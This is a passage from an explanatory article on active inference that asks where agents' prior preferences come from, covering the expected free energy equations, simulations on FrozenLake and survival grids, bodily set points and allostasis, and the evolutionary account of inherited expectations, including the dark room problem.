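# Where prior preferences come from in active inference: set points, evolution and learning

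## What is a prior preference?

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it to explain brains, and engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. In this theory, all three serve to keep an agent's observations probable under its own model of the world. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) starts from the premise that an agent, living or artificial, can persist only if it keeps its sensory signals within viable ranges. A fish, for example, senses water around it for nearly all of its life, and it acts to keep sensing it.

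A prior preference is active inference's counterpart of a goal. It is a probability distribution over outcomes, or over states of the world, that gives high probability to whatever the agent acts to bring about. Researchers write it as C. Most computer scientists would instead use the reward of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical signal. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, point out that such a reward is part of the environment, so every new environment has to supply its own. An agent has its own prior preference and would pursue it in any environment, which raises the question of how the agent acquired it.

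### The agent's model and its surprise

An active inference agent cannot observe the state of the world directly. It has to infer hidden states (s) from its observations (o), much as someone in a dark kitchen infers a refrigerator from its hum. To do this it uses a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states and the agent's own actions produce observations. In its simplest form the model is a joint probability, P(o, s) = P(o|s) P(s), which multiplies how likely each observation is in a given state by how likely that state is.

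Most simulations in this literature use discrete models, with finite lists of states and observations and time that moves in steps. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (2024), which presents a software library for building active inference agents, lists five standard components. A holds the probability of each observation in each state. B holds the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. D holds the agent's belief about its starting state, and E holds its habits, or tendencies towards certain courses of action. C holds the agent's prior preferences.

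Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an observation, −ln P(o), and does not imply a feeling. It is measured in nats, and each additional nat means the observation is about 2.7 times less probable. An observation with probability one half has a surprise of about 0.7 nats, and a one-in-a-thousand observation has about 6.9. To calculate surprise exactly, an agent would have to sum over every hidden state that might have produced the observation, and there are usually far too many. It therefore uses variational free energy, which it can calculate and which is never lower than the surprise. The theory defines perception as adjusting beliefs to lower variational free energy.

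### How an agent scores a plan

Perception deals with observations that have already arrived. To act, an agent has to compare observations that it has not yet made. It considers policies, which in this literature are simply sequences of actions such as "right, right, down", and gives each one a score, the expected free energy G. Lower is better. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, an introduction that also compares the theory with reinforcement learning, write the score as the sum of two terms:

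G(π) = Σₒ Q(o|π) ln [ Q(o|π) / P(o|C) ] + Σₛ Q(s|π) H(o|s)

Here π is the policy, and Q is what the agent predicts will happen if it follows that policy. The first term, risk, measures how far the predicted outcomes, Q(o|π), diverge from the preferred ones, P(o|C), and is the only term that contains C. The second term, ambiguity, penalizes policies that lead to places where observations reveal little, such as a dark room. H(o|s) is the uncertainty about what the agent would observe in state s.

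Suppose an agent's C gives probability 0.9 to feeling warm and 0.1 to feeling cold, and its sensations are perfectly reliable, so that ambiguity is zero. A plan that leaves it warm half of the time has a risk of 0.51 nats, and a plan that keeps it warm all of the time has a risk of 0.11. A plan that leaves it warm nine times in ten has no risk, because its predictions match C exactly. Sajid and colleagues point out this oddity. An agent that maximises reward would try to spend all of its time in the best state, whereas an agent that minimises risk tries to visit outcomes in proportion to their probability under C. When C is sharply peaked, the two agents behave in nearly the same way.

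The agent then turns its policies' scores into probabilities, so that a policy with lower expected free energy is more likely. Models in which the agent also learns include another term, usually called novelty, which favours policies that would help it learn about A or B.

Modellers can put C on states instead of observations, and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) gives a version of risk for each case. The choice matters because some preferences over observations are inconsistent. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues) shows that this happens when observations are an imperfect guide to states. If a thermometer gives the wrong reading one time in ten, it reads "warm" only 90% of the time even in a room that is always warm, so no preference about the room corresponds to a preference for "warm" readings 99% of the time.

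### Writing a preference by hand

Modellers rarely write C directly as probabilities. They give each outcome a utility, U(o), and convert the utilities with the softmax function, which raises e to each utility and divides by the total:

P(o|C) = exp U(o) / Σ exp U(o′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible outcomes. Adding the same constant to every utility therefore multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Only the differences between utilities matter, so an outcome in this scheme is good only in the sense that it is more expected than the alternatives.

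*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) uses the same link in the other direction and treats a preference as proportional to the exponential of a reward, so any reward function can become a C. The agent's behaviour then depends on the rest of the score. Nuijten and colleagues show that an agent that minimises only the average surprise of its predicted outcomes under C behaves exactly like a reward maximiser. Risk differs from this average surprise by one extra term, which favours a spread of outcomes and accounts for the nine-times-in-ten behaviour above.

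Sajid and colleagues worked with a small version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment for learning algorithms. The lake is a grid of three squares by three. The agent starts in one corner and has up to 15 moves to find a Frisbee, the goal, without falling into a hole. It knows which two squares hold the goal and the hole, but at first it does not know which is which. At every step it observes its position and a score, which can be positive, negative or neutral. Sajid and colleagues set the utility of the positive score at 4 nats and that of the negative score at −4. If the neutral score sits at zero, the softmax gives these values:

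| Outcome | Utility (nats) | e to that power | Probability under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 4 | 54.6 | 98.2% |
| Plain ice | 0 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Hole | −4 | 0.018 | 0.03% |

The gap of 8 nats between goal and hole makes the goal e⁸ (about 3,000) times as expected as the hole. Utilities of 8, 4 and 0 would have produced the same last column. These figures work as an instruction to avoid the hole, because any plan likely to end there carries an enormous risk. They would be absurd as a forecast, since an agent that has just arrived on the lake has no evidence that it will find the Frisbee 3,000 times as often as the hole.

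Sajid and colleagues ran 200 trials of 500 episodes each and awarded 100 points whenever the agent reached the goal. The agent averaged 99.9 points when the goal stayed in one place, and 98.9 when they swapped the goal and the hole five times along the way.

The outcomes in C need not relate to survival. Torzoni, Maisto and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference*, built an agent that slides a one-kilogram mass along a simulated aluminium beam to bend the beam as much as possible. The agent has preferences only about the strength of the sensor signals. It uses its other readings only to work out how the beam is supported.

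### An agent with a flat C

Sajid and colleagues also removed the preferences from their FrozenLake agent and changed nothing else. C was then flat, meaning that every outcome had the same probability. The agent still moved with some purpose, but it fell into the hole as often as it reached the goal, and its average score dropped to 50.

This follows from the formula. When C is flat over n outcomes, risk reduces to ln n minus the agent's uncertainty about what it will observe. Adding ambiguity gives ln n minus the information that the agent expects its observations to provide about hidden states. Since ln n is constant, the best plan is the most informative one. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) makes the same point more generally, that removing preferences from expected free energy leaves a drive to gain information. On the frozen lake, the agent learns where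 both the hole and the goal are by reaching either one, so it has no reason to favour either. Sajid and colleagues add that if the lake doesn't change, the agent has nothing left to find out once it knows the layout, and its behaviour loses its purpose.

In a second set of runs, with 100 agents, the flat version reached the goal in 44% of episodes and took nearly nine moves on average, compared with about three for agents that preferred the goal. Another agent in these runs had a C that marked the hole as bad but rated the goal the same as plain ice. It never reached the goal. Either of the two squares might have been the hole, and neither offered anything better than the ice it was standing on, so it wandered until its moves ran out.

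### Preferences and predictions

Active inference uses the same word, "prior", and the same mathematics for what an agent expects in the ordinary sense and for what it wants. This is part of the theory's appeal and a regular source of confusion. An agent revises an ordinary prediction when it turns out to be wrong. If the FrozenLake agent believes that the hole is on the right and then finds the Frisbee there, it changes its belief. Its prior preference, C, does not change, however many times it falls in. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) describes risk as a contrast between how things are and how they should be for the agent. The agent updates its beliefs about how things are during the task, but its preferences about how they should be stay fixed.

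Champion and colleagues criticise earlier work for identifying C with the probability that the generative model gives to observations. That probability is a forecast that follows from the agent's beliefs about the world, whereas C is a target that the modeller adds. Sources also differ on whether C is part of the generative model. The Julia library includes it among the model's parameters, while *Active inference for action-unaware agents* lists the preferred distribution as a separate component of the agent.

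Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, raise a deeper version of the worry. Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief ought to change to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world changes to match it. Some defenders of predictive theories of the brain propose dropping this distinction and explaining behaviour with predictions alone. Yon and colleagues answer that one mental state cannot represent both that my hand is at my side and that I would like it to be holding a mug. For a single prediction to serve as both belief and desire, defenders have to suppose that the brain gives less weight to sensory evidence while it acts. Yet people who reach for an object can watch their own hand and correct it when something knocks it off course.

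This objection counts against models in which one prediction serves as both belief and preference. It has much less force against the discrete models described here, which represent the two separately. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, present this separation as an advantage because their agent can believe that it is in one state while preferring an outcome that has not yet happened, and the tension between the two drives its choice of policy. The separation also raises the question of where C comes from. Evidence would supply an ordinary prediction, but an agent that holds C fixed against the evidence must have got it from somewhere else.

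### What fills C?

The equations above determine how an agent pursues a given C, but not what C contains. They would work equally well for an agent that sought out holes. In most simulations the modeller chooses the content. Torresan and colleagues remark that the literature has given "hardly any attention" to how this should be done, and their own experiment suggests that the choice affects how well agents learn. They asked agents to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one, and varied only C. When C specified a particular square for every step, all ten agents reached the far corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. When C specified only the final corner, agents learned more slowly and kept making mistakes, although they eventually discovered all six of the shortest routes.

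An animal has no modeller to set its preferences, so they need another source, and researchers have proposed three. The first is the body's set points, the values at which it works to keep variables such as temperature. These could serve directly as the outcomes an animal expects. The second is natural selection, which could have favoured ancestors that expected, and therefore sought, the conditions in which their kind survives. The third is learning, since an agent could count the outcomes it meets and come to prefer the most frequent ones.

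Different preferences within one animal may have different origins. *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals*, a paper about a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, treats preferences for being safe and fed as probably hardwired, but allows that goals tied to particular circumstances can change. There is also some doubt about whether this vocabulary fits simple organisms. The standard textbook, *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, describes living things as having an "optimism bias", a belief that the states they prefer are the likely ones. One reviewer of the book could not see how a bacterium could hold beliefs about what is likely.

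## How do bodily set points serve as preferences, and what moves them?

A healthy person's temperature stays near 37 °C because the body shivers and sends less blood to the skin in the cold, and sweats and sends more in the heat. In the 1920s the American physiologist Walter Cannon named this steadiness homeostasis. He explained it by automatic feedback, in which a departure from the usual value triggers a process that reverses it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby later used the term "essential variables" for quantities, such as temperature and blood acidity, that must stay within certain bounds for an animal to survive.

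Active inference restates both ideas in terms of probability. *Consciousness in active inference* (Deane, 2021) treats Ashby's essential variables as high-precision prior preferences, which give nearly all their probability to a narrow range of bodily states. An overheated animal still expects its normal temperature, so it has to act to restore it, for instance by finding a shady tree. *Losing Ourselves* (Deane, Miller and Wilkinson, 2020) calls these expectations "goal priors". On this view an animal's C starts with its physiology, so a physiologist could measure at least part of what a modeller usually makes up.

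### A set point as a belief

Stephan, Manjaly and colleagues (2016), in *Allostatic Self-efficacy*, gave this idea a mathematical form as part of a theory of fatigue and depression. An ordinary set point is a single value, like the number on a thermostat. Stephan and colleagues replace it with a normal distribution over a bodily state x:

p(x) = N(x; μ, σ²)

The mean, μ, is the set point. The variance, σ², expresses how much deviation from it the body can tolerate, and the inverse of the variance is the precision, π. Blood oxygen would have a very narrow distribution and blood pressure a wider one. Stephan and colleagues place these beliefs in local circuits of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and the spinal cord, which control the body's automatic responses. A belief here is a probability distribution that a circuit encodes, and the animal need not be aware of it.

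The surprise of a bodily state under this distribution grows with the square of its distance from the set point. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every value of x, it comes to:

cost = (x − μ)² / 2σ²

Suppose that μ is 37.0 °C and, for illustration, σ is 0.5 °C. A temperature of 38.5 °C is three standard deviations from the mean, which adds 3²/2 = 4.5 nats of surprise and makes it about 90 times less expected than 37.0 °C. Suppose also that blood pressure has a mean of 120 mmHg and a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. A reading of 130 mmHg is one standard deviation from the mean, which adds 0.5 nats and makes it only about 1.6 times less expected than 120 mmHg. Dividing each deviation by its σ puts temperature and blood pressure on a single scale, so an agent can compare a plan that would overheat it with a plan that would raise its blood pressure. Modellers use the same scale for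 utilities, so 4.5 nats of added surprise is a utility of −4.5.

The normal distribution is a convenient choice. It makes 35.5 °C and 38.5 °C equally bad, although people can survive much larger falls in temperature than rises. It also has no cutoffs, whereas Ashby's variables have limits beyond which the animal dies. A modeller could use a skewed distribution without changing the rest of the argument.

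### From error to correction

Stephan and colleagues then derive a reflex that acts on such a belief. Receptors report the current temperature, and the circuit compares their report with the one it would receive at the set point. The difference is the prediction error. The circuit multiplies this error by the precision of the belief, and the result determines how strongly the body responds. If the report is simply the temperature itself, the rule is:

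rate of change of x = −π (x − μ) / λ

Here λ is a time constant that depends on how quickly the body can change the variable. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the precision is 4. At 38.5 °C the error is 1.5, so the response has a strength of 6, in arbitrary units. When sweating has lowered the temperature to 37.75 °C, the strength is 3, and at 37 °C the response stops. With a standard deviation of 1, a temperature of 38.5 °C would produce a response of only 1.5, and the body would cool a quarter as fast. A narrower range therefore means a stronger correction. The time constant is long for hormones and very short for the reflex that steadies blood pressure, so a variable with a wide range can still recover quickly if its time constant is short.

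The circuit gets information about body temperature only from the receptors. If the receptors always read one degree too high, the reflex would hold the body at 36 °C and register no error.

A prediction error can also change a belief, and in ordinary perception it does. The belief then moves towards the report by a fraction that depends on the two precisions:

new μ = μ + [π_data / (π + π_data)] × (report − μ)

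If a temperature reading were as precise as the set-point belief, a reading of 38.5 °C would shift the set point from 37 °C to 37.75 °C, and the body would correct only half of the overheating. Stephan and colleagues prevent this by fixing the set point's mean and precision so that readings cannot change them. The brain still has to register that the body is hot, and in their account separate estimates in the cortex do this.

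This arrangement partly answers the objection by Yon and colleagues. The usual reply is that the brain gives its senses less weight while it acts. Stephan and colleagues doubt this would work for the inside of the body, because signals from there never stop and hormones can take a long time to act. They assume instead that the circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem send no error signals back to the cortical regions that adjust the circuits' targets. They support this by noting that these regions lack a well-formed layer IV, which receives such signals elsewhere in the cortex. The anatomy fits the assumption but does not establish it, and they present the whole model as a starting point.

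### Fever and other moving set points

An infection can raise the body's temperature set point, which Stephan and colleagues represent as μ. A patient at the start of a fever may shiver and ask for a blanket at 37.5 °C, although that is already warmer than usual. When the fever breaks, the same patient sweats at that temperature because the set point has fallen again. A runner who overheats on a summer day sweats from the beginning because the set point has not risen. Physiologists trace the change during fever to the hypothalamus, where substances that the body releases during an infection alter the activity of the neurons that regulate temperature.

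The table shows how this changes the penalty for each temperature, in nats. The second column uses the values from the earlier example, the third moves the set point to 39 °C, and the last keeps it at 37 °C but doubles the standard deviation.

| Temperature | Set point 37, s.d. 0.5 | Set point 39, s.d. 0.5 | Set point 37, s.d. 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.0 °C | 0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 37.5 °C | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.1 |
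| 38.5 °C | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 39.0 °C | 8.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

With the raised set point, a normal temperature has the highest penalty in the table, and shivering reduces that penalty. Doubling the standard deviation also lowers the penalty for 38.5 °C, but it gives the body no reason to warm up. Shivering is therefore good evidence that the mean has moved and the body hasn't merely become more tolerant.

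Blood pressure can rise before the body needs it to. For example, a sprinter's heart rate and blood pressure begin to rise before the race starts. Normally a reflex would slow the heart and bring the pressure back down. During exercise this reflex still works, but it keeps blood pressure around a higher level.

Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word allostasis, meaning "stability through change", in 1988 for regulation of this kind. They thought that the standard picture of homeostasis was too rigid and had the body respond only after something went wrong. In *Emotion and allostatic control*, Caria and Pezzulo draw the now common contrast that homeostatic regulation corrects a deviation that has already occurred, while allostatic regulation adjusts the body to demands that the brain predicts. Ivan Pavlov's earlier research on digestion had shown an example of allostatic regulation,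 in which the stomach and pancreas release enzymes before food arrives.

Some set points also move on a schedule. *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers* (Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy, 2020) attributes the daily rhythms of body temperature and blood pressure to regular changes in the brain's expectations about them. For temperature, a moving mean fits better than a fixed set point with a wide range. Both would allow a daily swing of half a degree or so, but the body actively lowers its temperature before sleep. Blood vessels in the hands and feet widen, which warms the hands and feet and lets heat escape.

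### Moved targets, tighter ranges and overriding plans

A brain that foresees a disturbance can prepare by moving the set point, changing how precisely it holds the set point, or leaving both alone and following a plan that tolerates a temporary deviation. Researchers call all three allostasis, but only moving the set point changes which bodily state the animal prefers most.

Stephan and colleagues simulated the first two methods with an unnamed bodily variable, which started with a set point of 1 and a precision of 1. Three times, a disturbance of size 1.5 pushed the variable away from its set point. The first time, the reflex brought it back. Before the second disturbance, a higher level of the system predicted another fall and raised the set point to 2. The variable rose to 2 before the disturbance arrived, so the fall left it well above the danger threshold. The higher level only had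 to change the set point, without specifying any action, because the reflex moved the variable to the new value.

Before the last disturbance, the higher level could predict that something would happen but not in which direction, so moving the set point might have made matters worse. It raised the precision from 1 to 4 instead. For an error of 1.5, the formula above then gives 4.5 nats instead of 1.1, and the reflex responds four times as strongly. The simulated variable recovered much faster, but it also became more jittery, because a more precise reflex reacts more strongly to noise in the sensory signal. Stephan and colleagues changed the set point and precision themselves at suitable moments and did not model the higher level that made the predictions. The simulation therefore shows how the body could act on a forecast but not how it could make one.

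Active inference explains plans that override a bodily need by their expected free energy. Corcoran and colleagues give the example of a hungry person who could order fast food or go to the supermarket and cook. Ordering would end the hunger sooner, but the person may still choose to cook because of expected benefits to health, finances or social life. The set point for blood sugar and its precision can stay the same, because the plan to cook has the lower expected free energy overall, even though it allows more error at first by leaving the person hungrier for the next hour. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) describes bodily regulation as a hierarchy from reflexes such as sweating to purposeful actions such as seeking shelter or buying an umbrella. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural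 control*, use a similar hierarchy to explain how bodily needs come to attach to particular foods and cues.

Overriding a target, moving it and changing precision should have different observable effects. Someone who holds their breath under water feels a growing urge to breathe, because the plan to stay under has overridden the target without moving it. A feverish patient who has reached 39 °C stops shivering, because the target is now 39 °C. A change in precision would make the body respond more or less strongly to deviations in either direction, but would leave the resting value where it was.

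A bodily change can reflect both a new set point and a departure from the usual one. When an animal notices a predator, its heart rate and blood pressure rise before anything has disturbed its body. Corcoran and colleagues, following Stephan and colleagues, treat this as a change in set points. They add that the new state may itself be surprising because it is unusual for the animal. The resulting error then travels up the brain's hierarchy, where it may produce the feelings of acute stress. The animal tolerates the error because being eaten would be far more surprising. This explanation requires the brain to hold at least two expectations about blood pressure, one that changes quickly and has risen in the emergency, and one that changes more slowly and reflects what is normal. The single distribution in the reflex equation cannot represent both.

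In *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using active inference* (2022), Alexander Tschantz and colleagues simulated several kinds of control based on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state. *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference* (Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues, 2024) describes how the models build on one another. The simplest agent corrected deviations from its set point by reflex. A second version adjusted its set point according to what it inferred about its surroundings, so an external cue could change the target before the body was affected. The most elaborate version added a planner of the kind introduced in the previous section. It preferred a body temperature of zero, on a scale where zero is the set point, and chose actions by predicting how far each would take it from that value.

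Only the last of these agents has a C in the strict sense. In the reflexes, the set point is a prior that drives action directly, without any comparison of possible futures. Researchers describe both as preferences, but an animal could have a precise set point for blood acidity that its planning system never uses. A modeller who copied a list of physiological set points into C might therefore credit the animal with goals that it does not pursue deliberately.

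### When correction keeps failing

The simulations by Tschantz and colleagues also show how an agent can lose a preference. When the agent's belief about the set point was too imprecise compared with the signals from its body, it stopped correcting its temperature and revised the set point to match what it sensed. A set point can evidently serve as a preference only while the belief about it is precise enough to withstand conflicting signals. Stephan and colleagues ruled out this revision by fixing the set point. Whyte and colleagues call the loss of the preference a failure of autonomic regulation and suggest a possible link to autism, in which heightened sensitivity to sensory input can occur together with weaker bodily responses.

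Stephan and colleagues theorize that when regulation fails for a long time, the set point stays the same and surprise stays high, but the brain changes its belief about its ability to control the body. They propose that people first experience this change as fatigue, which may be useful because it saves energy when no available action helps. If the failure continues, the belief may spread into a general sense of helplessness and contribute to depression.

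Harrison, Gracias and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience phenotypes derived from an active inference account of allostasis*, allow for more lasting changes in the body's targets. They cite evidence that the strength of a stress response, and how completely a person recovers from it, can alter the baseline to which the body returns. They propose four types of people, or phenotypes. The fragile and durable types accumulate wear and tear from repeated stress (allostatic load). The resilient type recovers, and the "pro-entropic" type becomes better at accommodating stress. Harrison and colleagues attribute these types to a mixture of genes, development, experience and environment.

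The proposal would make a person's bodily preferences partly a product of that person's history. But it is a theoretical classification, and the pro-entropic type is hypothetical. A changed baseline is also ambiguous evidence that a set point has moved. A person whose blood pressure remains high after years of stress may have acquired a higher set point, or may have the same set point but a body that can no longer reach it. Distinguishing the two would require raising and lowering the pressure and observing where the reflexes return it.

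### Changing the preference or sharpening the signal

An animal with several needs has to decide which to deal with first. It might do this by changing its preferences, so that water becomes more attractive as thirst grows. It might also change the precision of its senses, so that it pays closer attention to signals of thirst. Sensory precision determines how reliably the animal detects a deviation from a set point, whereas the precision of the set point itself determines how strongly the animal objects to that deviation.

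*Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in simulations. The agent lives on a six-by-six grid with one square of food and one of water. Its food and water reserves start at a maximum of ten levels and fall by one at each step. Eating relieves hunger, and a drink restores a third of the full water reserve. To drink, the agent has to go under water, which uses two of its six levels of oxygen per step. Oxygen recovers on land at one level per step. The agent dies if its food, water or oxygen runs out. It plans three steps ahead and perceives its needs only through unreliable signals.

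In the baseline agent, the signal for each need is correct 65% of the time and the preferences stay fixed. A second agent makes the signal 90% reliable for whichever need it believes is closest to being fatal, while the other two signals fall to 52.5%, so the total stays the same. A third keeps its signals unchanged but increases its preference for food or water in line with its estimated hunger or thirst. A fourth does both. Grimbly and colleagues ran each agent on 11 layouts of the grid, with eight random seeds per layout and 20 episodes of up to 120 steps.

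| Version | Average share of episode survived | Steps out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.56 | 67 |
| Changing preferences | 0.67 | 80 |
| Changing sensory precision | 0.83 | 100 |
| Both | 0.94 | 113 |

Changing sensory precision clearly helped (95% interval 0.12 to 0.44), but the benefit of changing preferences alone was uncertain (95% interval −0.06 to 0.27). Changing preferences alone helped on the five layouts where the baseline agent did badly and hurt on the other six. This suggested that a strong preference makes the agent focus on a single need, which would be useful in a crisis but wasteful otherwise.

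Grimbly and colleagues tested that idea on 72 new layouts, fixing their analysis before seeing the results. The idea failed, because changing preferences had practically no effect (−0.008) on the 24 hardest layouts and helped most on the easiest ones. Across all 72, changing preferences improved survival by 0.08 on average. Sharper signals also helped, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate effects. The ranking by difficulty was crude, because the baseline agent survived the same ten or so steps on 51 of the layouts, roughly as long as an agent can last without eating or drinking. On the hardest layouts, food or water may often have been beyond the agent's three-step planning horizon, in which case a stronger preference for them would have made little difference.

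The comparison was also somewhat uneven. Food on the grid relieves hunger, but nothing there supplies oxygen, so the agent that changed its preferences could protect its oxygen only indirectly, while the other could attend to oxygen directly. The "attention" in the main experiment also improved both the body's signals and the agent's trust in them. In a further test on six of the layouts, Grimbly and colleagues changed only the trust, and survival still rose by 0.33.

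The two methods affected survival to different degrees, and they also differed on other measurements. On the original layouts, sharper signals made the agent more certain about its needs. Changing preferences kept its most endangered need further from the fatal limit, by about 5% of that need's range. It also led the agent through a narrower range of bodily states, so the agent learned less about the states it rarely visited. There is some evidence that people use the sensory method. Whyte and colleagues report a study in which participants tapped along with their heartbeat. A model fitted to the taps indicated that healthy participants gave their heartbeat signals more precision when they held their breath, whereas patients with conditions such as depression and anxiety did not. An animal that suddenly gives priority to water may therefore be sensing its thirst more precisely, without any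 change in its preferences.

### Why 37?

The account in this section specifies where the brain might store a set point, how the set point produces a correction and how higher levels could adjust it, but it does not explain why the set point has a particular value. The reflex equation works equally well with a human's body temperature of 37 °C or a chicken's of about 41 °C. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes*, a mathematical paper that derives this type of control from the free energy principle, sets every target at zero and notes that any other set point would work.

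In the simulations, the modellers supplied the set points themselves, just as Sajid and colleagues supplied the utilities on the frozen lake. Stephan and colleagues chose a set point of 1, and Tschantz and colleagues chose zero. Grimbly and colleagues calculated hunger and thirst as distances from a reference level of 15, but the reserves in their main experiment could never rise above 10, so their agent was always a little hungry, even when full. These choices are reasonable for testing a mechanism.

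Higher goals explain temporary changes in lower set points better than they explain resting values. Blood pressure rises to 150 because the animal has to run, and it has to run because it expects to remain alive. Corcoran and colleagues describe a deeply ingrained expectation to survive that underlies the animal's other expectations. In a case like this, the higher goal and the situation together determine what the body needs. But chickens and humans can both be said to expect survival, and that expectation is compatible with a resting temperature of 41 °C as well as 37 °C. To get from survival to a particular temperature, one would need to know how the animal's enzymes, insulation and food supply make that temperature a good one, and how its hypothalamus came to reflect those facts.

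Stephan and colleagues answer the last part by appealing to natural selection, which would tend to eliminate circuits whose beliefs served the animal badly. Bodily set points are a plausible place to find an animal's first preferences, but because this answer relies on a process outside the reflex and the planner, they are only an intermediate step in explaining where preferences come from.

### Stable values with no stored target

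A harder objection is that some steady values in the body may have no set point. Suppose a person always eats 2,450 kilocalories a day and burns 35 kilocalories a day per kilogram of body weight. At 70 kilograms, the two amounts are equal. If the person gains weight, they burn more than they eat until they return to 70 kilograms. If they lose weight, the reverse happens. Their weight is stable at 70 kilograms, although no part of the body represents that number or compares anything with it. Some physiologists call this a settling point.

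The difficulty for active inference is that the same arithmetic also describes a reflex with a target. The daily surplus for a person of weight w is:

2,450 − 35w = 35 × (70 − w)

The left side describes two processes that happen to balance. The right side has the form of Stephan and colleagues' rule, with a set point of 70 and a strength of 35. An observer who recorded only the person's weight could not tell which description was true. Body fat may be a mixed case. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and when fat is low, the shortage of leptin activates neurons in the hypothalamus that promote hunger. This feedback could stabilise weight without any neuron computing the difference between current fat and a desired amount. Even for temperature, some physiologists argue that shivering, sweating and changes in blood flow each have their own threshold, and that 37 °C is simply where these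 responses balance.

Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system may behave as if it minimised free energy without performing any such calculation, and they regard it as an open question how literally to take the theory. They also note that physiologists have proposed many alternatives to the fixed set point, and argue that a distribution with an adjustable mean and precision suits this more flexible picture. Their argument addresses the complaint that set points are too rigid, but not the complaint that in some cases there is nothing to adjust.

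Interventions could separate the two possibilities, which observation cannot do. In Stephan and colleagues' reflex, changing the precision alters how fast the variable returns but not where it returns to. In the balance, a change that alters the speed of return also alters where the variable settles. If the person's body began to burn 40 kilocalories per kilogram instead of 35, their weight would return faster after a disturbance, but it would settle at about 61 kilograms instead of 70. Fever provides some evidence that temperature has a real target, because shivering, blood flow and the wish for a blanket all shift together, as they would if they shared a reference. But a chemical signal that moved several separate thresholds at once could produce the same pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

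The answer affects what a theory of preferences has to explain. If the brain stores a target temperature, the theory has to explain how that target got there. If a person weighs 70 kilograms only because the energy they eat and burn balances at that weight, they have no preference for 70 kilograms to explain, and a modeller who writes 70 into C would be treating an outcome of physiology as a goal.

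## Are preferences expectations inherited from ancestors?

Karl Friston explains an animal's first preferences as expectations it inherits. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) presents this idea as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Christopher Thornton) and a philosopher (Andy Clark). The physicist summarizes the theory as "avoid surprises and you will last longer", and adds that evolution supplies the "prior beliefs that define what is surprising". On this view, a trout expects to be in water because its ancestors lived in water, and it acts on that expectation when the stream gets shallow.

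### From survival to expectation

The argument runs from a fact about survival to a claim about what animals want:

1. A living thing persists only while it stays within a narrow range of states. A trout, for example, has to be in water.
2. Anyone who checked on living members of a species at random moments would therefore nearly always find them in those states. Given the kind of organism, the states are probable.
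3. This means that an organism has low surprise in its typical states and high surprise elsewhere.
4. If an organism expects its typical states and acts to make the expectation come true, it will return to them after a disturbance, and so it will persist.
5. Organisms that persist can leave descendants, which inherit the expectation.

*Waking and dreaming consciousness* adds that the average of surprise over time is entropy, a measure of how widely a system's states are scattered. An organism that keeps its surprise low therefore resists disorder. So far, though, the argument only describes which states organisms occupy. Something can occupy a narrow range of states without expecting anything, as a boulder on a lake bed does.

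The "if" in step 4 introduces the idea of expectation. *A tale of two densities* presents this idea as a heuristic way of speaking, in which "organisms expect to be in their characteristic phenotypic states". Here, an organism's phenotype is the range of states typical of its kind.

*The Markov blankets of life* illustrates this inheritance with a creature on a riverbank. The creature has no expectations about water, so it goes in to find out what happens, and drowns. Some generations later, its relatives keep away from the bank because they have the prior belief that "creatures like me are not found in water". This belief describes where the creatures live, but it works as an aversion to water. The drowned creature could not pass on what it learned, so the belief has to come from natural selection among relatives that already differed in how they behaved near rivers.

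### Why not stay in a dark room?

If animals avoid surprise, it seems they should find the most predictable place they can, such as a dark, silent room, and stay there. They don't, and critics call this the dark room problem. The mathematician David Mumford had suggested something similar in 1992, though as an observation about the cortex rather than an objection.

Friston replies that the problem comes from confusing the variability of the sensations themselves, which is zero in a room where nothing changes, with their average surprise under the agent's own model. Suppose that a person's model gives darkness a probability of one third in any given hour and light a probability of two thirds. An ordinary day then has an average surprise of 0.64 nats per hour. In the dark room, the surprise is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, every hour, however long the person stays. Friston and colleagues point out that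 some animals do expect darkness, namely those that live in caves. If such an animal's model gives darkness a probability of 99%, its surprise in the same room is only 0.01 nats per hour.

A creature built to expect food and light would find the dark room surprising and leave, so avoiding surprise need not lead it to stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an aversion to low blood sugar as an example of a belief that natural selection could supply. Whether a creature leaves the room therefore depends on what it expects, and Clark remarks in the conversation that the task is now to explain how we came to be the kind of creatures we are.

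### Predicting hunger and acting on it

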